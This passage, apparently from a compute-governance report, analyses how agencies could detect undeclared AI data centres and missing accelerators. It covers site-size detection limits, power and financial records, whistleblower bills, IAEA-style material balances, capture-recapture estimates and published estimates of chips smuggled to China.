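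If the world total is now about 45 million H100e, the database leaves out roughly 24 million. Even at the top of the interval, it would leave out more than 9 million. An agency can reduce this number quickly by collecting declarations and matching them to known buildings, which would leave far fewer places to search.

### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how much evidence remains as a site gets smaller. They assume roughly one kilowatt per H100e, which is about right for a site full of H100s.

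| Site, H100e | Power | Cooling equipment | Others with similar equipment or power use | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Factories, large campuses, cryptocurrency mines | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much lower |
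| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | Very low |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s doesn't need towers, and its chillers look like those on a hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

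These sizes change with the chips, because a site's visibility depends on its electrical power and heat rather than on the computing power used to set a legal threshold. A 10-megawatt site has about 12,300 H100e at the B200 ratio above, but would have about 4,800 with Huawei's Ascends.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was described as a small university cluster.

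Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range, or lower for a better program. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published.

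They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms in a large search. Suppose an agency scanned 100,000 industrial buildings, 20 of which were undeclared data centres. If the classifier found all 20 but also flagged 1% of the others, the agency would have about 1,000 false alarms to check. The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical and describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far.

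All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

One rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster is the number of chips whose owners nobody has identified, estimated at around a million. That ceiling may be too low, because analysts can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A company or government could therefore build a secret site with chips that analysts have already traced to it.

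### Electricity and financial records

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. A utility could search its billing records for customers with steady, high demand. At 10 megawatts, there would be few enough of these customers to check, but many would be something else, such as cryptocurrency mines, paper mills or chemical plants, which also run day and night. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten see no way to distinguish a data centre from a cold store or a telephone exchange.

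Electricity records are more useful when an agency combines them with satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses a steady 10 megawatts deserves a visit, even though neither its appearance nor its power use would be suspicious alone.

Utilities will see less of this demand in future, because developers are generating more electricity on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Cleanview has counted more than 8.8 gigawatts of permitted engines and turbines from Caterpillar alone at the US projects it tracks. The agency could still find gas turbines, which require air-quality permits and are easy to see from above. But it could use another country's billing records only if the utility or government there cooperated, and a government that was hiding data centres would refuse.

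Spending can also reveal large sites. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, 100 megawatts cost $3.8 billion, 10 megawatts cost $380 million, and 0.1 megawatts cost $3.8 million. A $3.8 million payment is an ordinary equipment purchase, but a private company would struggle to spend $380 million without lenders, insurers or auditors knowing. Banks also usually have to find out who is behind a holding company.

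Financial records are better for identifying an owner than for finding a building, because the address on an invoice may be a head office or a freight warehouse. They are also little help when a government pays from a secret budget. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only two include financial intelligence, while six include satellites and five include monitoring electricity use.

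### Whistleblowers

A technician who installs servers may know which chips arrived, how many there were and who uses them. Even a vague tip can give analysts a place to look. Small sites employ fewer people, though, so fewer could come forward.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would reward people who report illegal chip exports to BIS. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives its main terms:

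- An informant whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected.
- BIS would have to open a secure reporting website within 120 days of the bill becoming law.
- A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, with updates to the informant every 30 days.
- BIS would keep informants' identities confidential, and employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports.

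The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a similar bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the full House does not appear to have voted on either. The Senate bill is not among the three chip bills that Eastland names as cleared for the annual defence bill. It will lapse when Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the House acts first.

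National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a Justice Department pilot programme through which informants can already report corporate crime, including export violations. They can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, but mainly over fraud against the government or unpaid tariffs.

Under the new bill, a $50 million fine would bring an informant between $5 million and $15 million. But BIS can share only what it collects, and a smuggler with no assets within reach of US courts may never pay. The bill concerns exports, so it would not reward someone who reports an undeclared data centre in Ohio full of legally bought chips. A country that wants such reports would have to make it an offence not to declare a data centre, and reward people who report the offence.

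### Why the network stays out of sight

An agency could use all these sources and still not know whether 50,000 accelerators at a site form one cluster or fifty, because the switches and most of the cables are indoors. Images taken during construction sometimes show where the rows of racks will go, but not how the network will connect them.

Power readings don't reveal whether a site has fewer switches than usual either. On Epoch AI's figures, all the computing equipment outside the AI servers uses about 12% of IT power, so a site with half the usual number of switches would use at most 6% less. That difference is far too small to detect when the estimate of total power could be wrong by 40%.

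Air-quality permits cover generators, and building permits cover walls, wiring and plumbing. Invoices may list switches, but they don't show which ports the staff connected. Intercepting internet traffic would not help much, because the accelerators in a training run exchange data over the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the traffic leaving the building is modest and intermittent.

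A network engineer who had worked at the site could describe its layout from memory, but the agency would still have to send inspectors inside to check whether the description was accurate and whether anyone had rewired the cluster since.

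## Estimating what the inventory misses

Every record of hardware is incomplete, but an agency can estimate what is missing by comparing two records. It also has to work out how wrong the estimate could be and how much training the missing chips could do.

### Two ideas from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Two terms from its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) are also useful for chip inventories.

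**Material unaccounted for** is the difference between a site's recorded stock and its actual stock, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for*. The IAEA calculates it the same way, as the unexplained remainder in the stock equation.

A plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid rarely finds that its records match its measurements exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA therefore states how accurate each figure is. In a store of sealed, numbered items, the records and the count should match exactly, and any difference means that a record is wrong or an item is missing.

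**A significant quantity** is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The plant's books could therefore balance while someone was stealing enough for a bomb. This is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

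Accelerators are numbered items, but an agency that estimates them from sales revenue has the same problem as the plutonium plant.

### What the missing chips could train

To set a significant quantity for chips, an agency has to convert a gap into training capacity:

operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × share of peak achieved × seconds

At 35% of peak speed, 100,000 H100e could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The table also shows how quickly different amounts of missed hardware could reach the draft treaty's threshold for banning training (10^24 operations) and the 2023 US order's threshold for reporting it (10^26).

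| Gap, H100e | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 4 × 10^24 | 22 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^25 | 40 hours | 167 days |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^27 | 24 minutes | 40 hours |

Developers now rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At that size, 100,000 missing H100e could have trained it in about three months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs have kept growing at that rate since Grok 4, one in December 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10^27 operations, and the same 100,000 H100e would need about 20 months to complete it. A gap of that size is therefore enough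 to repeat a leading training run from 2025, but no longer enough to keep up with the leading developers.

The significant quantity depends on what the agency wants to prevent. About 18,600 H100e could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 186 could perform 10^24. For export rules, the obvious choice is the November 2026 limit of about 760 H100s.

These figures assume that all the missing chips work together on one job, but some may be broken, in storage or spread among hundreds of owners, so the table gives an upper limit.

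### A material balance with error ranges

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If that were true of the world total, an estimated stock of 20 million H100e could be anywhere from 13 to 30 million. If owners declared 19 million, a million would seem to be missing, but the true gap could be as large as 11 million, or owners could have declared 6 million more than exist. Comparing the two totals therefore couldn't show whether a million were missing.

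The world total is probably more accurate than that, because some of the individual errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

combined error = √(error₁² + error₂² + …)

Suppose the total is the sum of 16 estimates of 1.25 million H100e each, and each estimate could be off by 500,000. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, leaving an error of about 2 million in the total. But if all 16 estimates rely on the same mistaken assumption about prices, the errors would add up and could reach 8 million. The true error is probably somewhere in between, and even an error of 2 million would make the total too imprecise to show whether 1 million H100e are missing.

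Some mistakes push the balance in a known direction. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals, so if owners had scrapped 2% of the 20 million, the balance would show 400,000 missing even if every declaration were correct. Bookkeeping errors can be larger. Before Epoch AI corrected its double count of Oracle's chips, an agency using its ownership total would have overestimated the missing hardware by about a million H100e.

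A balance for one country can be more precise. The example below is for a country that makes no accelerators.

| Item | H100e | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Imports | 1,500,000 | ±150,000 |
| Exports | 100,000 | ±20,000 |
| Retirements | 60,000 | ±20,000 |
| Closing stock | 3,240,000 | ±30,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | ±157,000 |

The gap is smaller than its possible error, so there may be nothing missing. Nearly all of the error comes from imports, which the agency estimated from customs values and average prices. Even if the agency measured everything else perfectly, the error would still be 150,000 H100e. If it instead got the importers' delivery records and reduced the import error to 30,000, the combined error would fall to 55,000. The gap would then be between 45,000 and 155,000 H100e, large enough to be worth investigating.

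An owner could still remove a few chips at a time. If 20,000 H100e disappeared in every period, each balance would look normal because the loss would be within its error of 55,000. After eight periods the loss would total 160,000, slightly more than the combined error of about 156,000 if the errors are independent. The agency should therefore also keep a running total, although with quarterly balances it would need about two years to notice this loss.

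### What changes with serial numbers

With serial numbers, the agency can compare lists instead of totals. It starts with every accelerator that the packaging plants and importers recorded, then removes those that owners declared or that have proof of disposal. The result is a list of the individual chips still unaccounted for and the last known holder of each.

Clerical errors remain, but they are easier to resolve. If clerks mistype 0.1% of the numbers for 20 million chips, 20,000 chips will seem to be missing. Most of those errors will also put an unknown number in some owner's declaration, usually one digit away from the right one. Software can match the missing numbers to the unknown ones, which leaves inspectors with a much shorter list.

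The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows how many chips can go unaccounted for when outsiders have only totals. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100e, nearly 150 times the limit in the November rule.

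Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. It had told US officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A list showing where Nvidia found each serial number would do much to settle the matter, because officials could look for duplicates and check a sample of the rest in person.

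Serial numbers also help when a chip turns up in the wrong place. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, citing Reuters, reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced servers found in Shanghai to shipments it sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte says it doesn't know how they reached China, but investigators can now question the buyer and check whether it still has its other servers.

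This method can't find chips that never entered any list, so the agency also needs a way to estimate what two lists have both missed.

### Estimating unseen sites from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch. An agency can estimate the number of data centres in the same way.

Suppose owners declare 400 sites. Analysts who haven't seen the declarations find 150 sites in satellite images, and 120 of those are among the 400. The declarations therefore include 80% of the sites that the analysts found. If they include 80% of all sites, the total is:

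400 × 150 ÷ 120 = 500

The two lists together contain 400 + 150 − 120 = 430 different sites, so about 70 of the estimated 500 are on neither. Accounting only for chance, the 95% range for the number missed is roughly 36 to 103.

The true number is probably higher, because large sites are more likely to be on both lists. Their owners usually have lawyers who file the forms, and their cooling equipment is easy to see from above. The table divides the same sites by size.

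| | Large | Small | All sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Found by satellite | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| On both lists | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 160 | 520 | 500 |
| Estimated on neither | 5 | 245 | 70 |

Estimating large and small sites separately gives 250 unseen sites instead of 70. Most of the 120 matches are large sites, which made the declarations look more complete than they were. The estimate for small sites is rough because it depends on only 15 matches, and the number unseen could be from about 70 to 390.

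The agency should also convert site counts into chip counts. If the five large sites have 20,000 H100e each and the 245 small ones have 500 each, the large sites have 100,000 in total and the small ones 122,500. The large sites are the more urgent problem, because each could be used on its own to train a substantial model.

The lists must also be independent. The estimate will be too low if analysts use declarations to decide where to look, because too many sites will be on both lists, and too high if they skip declared sites. Matching errors also bias the estimate. If ten of the 120 matches were missed because the addresses were written differently, the estimate of unseen sites would rise from 70 to 105.

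Dividing sites by size doesn't account for sites that owners leave out of their declarations and hide from satellites. These sites have no chance of being on either list, so the estimate misses them however many there are. A third source, such as electricity records or tips from employees, may include some of them.

### How many chips have reached China illegally

Diverted chips are the best-studied gap in inventories of the world's AI hardware. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the US think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 diverted chips reached China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist considered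 these claims unreliable.

Epoch AI has made two estimates of the total up to the end of 2025. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100e alleged in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for undetected cases, which gives 530,000 H100e. The second uses the sellers' market in China, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

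The share of cases that investigators detect is the biggest unknown. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

Epoch AI can't use the two-list method to narrow this range. Some of the chips on sale in China probably also appear in the indictments, but without serial numbers nobody can tell how many. If prosecutors and journalists recorded the serial numbers they saw, analysts could calculate the overlap instead of guessing the detection rate.

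The published estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figures to estimate 452,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the same figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates the total computing power available to China at about 2.7 million H100e, by adding up legal imports, diverted chips, Chinese production and foreign cloud use. A second ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese AI companies need 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but the second author already knew the first figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

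A newer estimate is much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many chips that is. If the figure is the rated power of the chips alone, 1.5 gigawatts would equal 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s (about 3.8 million H100e). If it includes the rest of the computing equipment, it would equal about 730,000 B200s (1.8 million H100e). Chips that arrived in 2026 probably explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate.

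By contrast, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware in October that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. Epoch AI's estimate is about 3%, while half a percent of 20 million H100e would be 100,000. However, court cases cover only diversions that prosecutors have discovered and decided to pursue.

| Source | Period | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
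| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |
| Nvidia | Recent court cases | Under 0.5% of controlled products | None given |

Trade data offer another check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' records for 2024–25. That would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. An agency should not add these chips to the other estimates, because many of them may already be counted there.

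Documents that name particular chips reveal far less. The US research group C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips in about six months of Chinese universities' purchase records. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade records for 2023–25. It says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

### What prosecutions add

Prosecutors can obtain invoices and private messages that outside analysts never see. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip investigations since the start of the current Trump administration.

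The largest case involves Super Micro. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers and at least $510 million worth went to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole order contained about 141,000 H100e. If H100e are proportional to value, the $510 million worth contained about 29,000, so an analyst's estimate for this case could vary almost fivefold depending on which figure they use. One defendant pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain unproven.

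Also in October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company over an alleged $300 million of servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. In Taiwan, prosecutors have accused nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers reached China. If each server had eight GPUs, 592 accelerators reached China. That would probably exceed the limit in the November rule, but it is a tiny part of each estimate above.

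Cases also take a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited the company that June. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports a senator's complaint that the department delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings. If the 111,000 H100e had gone to one cluster, that cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in 15 days.

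### Which components are hardest to track

The table ranks components from easiest to hardest to track. The order is a judgement, because a component can be easy to track in one way and hard in another.

| Component | Makers | Unique identity | Uses outside AI | Resale | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full accelerator racks | Few | Serial numbers, signed replies from newer chips | Few | Hard to move unnoticed | Power and cooling at large sites |
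| 2. NVLink switches | Nvidia | Serial number | Scientific computing | Little use without the rack | No |
| 3. High-bandwidth memory | Three main ones | Batch number | Few | Hard to reuse after packaging | No |
| 4. Single accelerators and small servers | Few chip designers, many server makers | Serial numbers, signed replies from newer chips | Some | Active market | Only in large groups |
| 5. Optical circuit switches | Several | Serial number | Some | Limited | No |
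| 6. InfiniBand switches | Mostly Nvidia | Serial number, hardware addresses | Supercomputers | Some | No |
| 7. Ethernet switches | Many, some unbranded | Serial number, hardware addresses | All data centres | Active market | No |
| 8. Network cards | Several | Serial number, hardware addresses | All kinds of servers | Active market, easy to carry | No |
| 9. Optical transceivers | Dozens | Serial number that sellers can rewrite | Telecoms, cloud services | Active market, interchangeable | No |
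| 10. Cables inside the building | Very many | Often none | Almost everything | Easy to replace | No |

Memory ranks high only because an agency can count it at three companies. Once the memory is installed in an accelerator, inspectors can track it only by tracking the accelerator.

Ethernet switches, transceivers and cables are the hardest to track and the least useful for finding hidden chips. An evader can buy them on the open market, so a shortage of them is unlikely to stop a secret cluster. An agency with limited staff should work down the list from the top, and use network equipment mainly to check sites it already knows about.

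### Grading gaps and choosing the next check

An agency will always have more gaps than its inspectors can investigate. It can grade each gap by comparing its size with its possible error and with the significant quantity.

| | Largest plausible gap is below the significant quantity | Largest plausible gap is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Could be zero | Record it and keep a running total | Get better data |
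| Cannot be zero | Correct the records | Investigate now |

If its significant quantity was 18,600, the country with 100,000 H100e unaccounted for started in the top right box, because the gap could have been as large as 257,000. Better import records moved it to the bottom right box.

The steps are:

1. **Rule out ordinary mistakes.** Check for confused units, chips in transit, double counting and retirements without a record.
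2. **State the gap as a range in H100e.** Include errors that several estimates might share.
3. **Set a deadline.** Use the time the missing chips would need to reach the training limit. For 100,000 H100e and a limit of 10^26 operations, the agency has 17 days.
4. **Choose the check that resolves the most H100e per day of work.** If one company was the last known holder of 40,000 H100e and inspectors need ten days to visit its warehouses, they resolve 4,000 a day. If another 60,000 are spread among 300 owners and each visit takes a day, they resolve only 200 a day.
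5. **Recalculate after each check.** A search that finds nothing should lower the estimate only for the places it covered.

If the agency always followed step 4, small owners would soon learn that nobody visits them. It should therefore choose perhaps one check in ten at random, which would also show how often its records are wrong where it had no suspicions.

Each country also needs separate grades for declared and undeclared hardware. The IAEA makes this distinction for nuclear material. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries, but for another 105 it concluded this only about declared material. A country could likewise account for every accelerator it had declared while the agency doing the inventory still had no basis for judging how many were undeclared.
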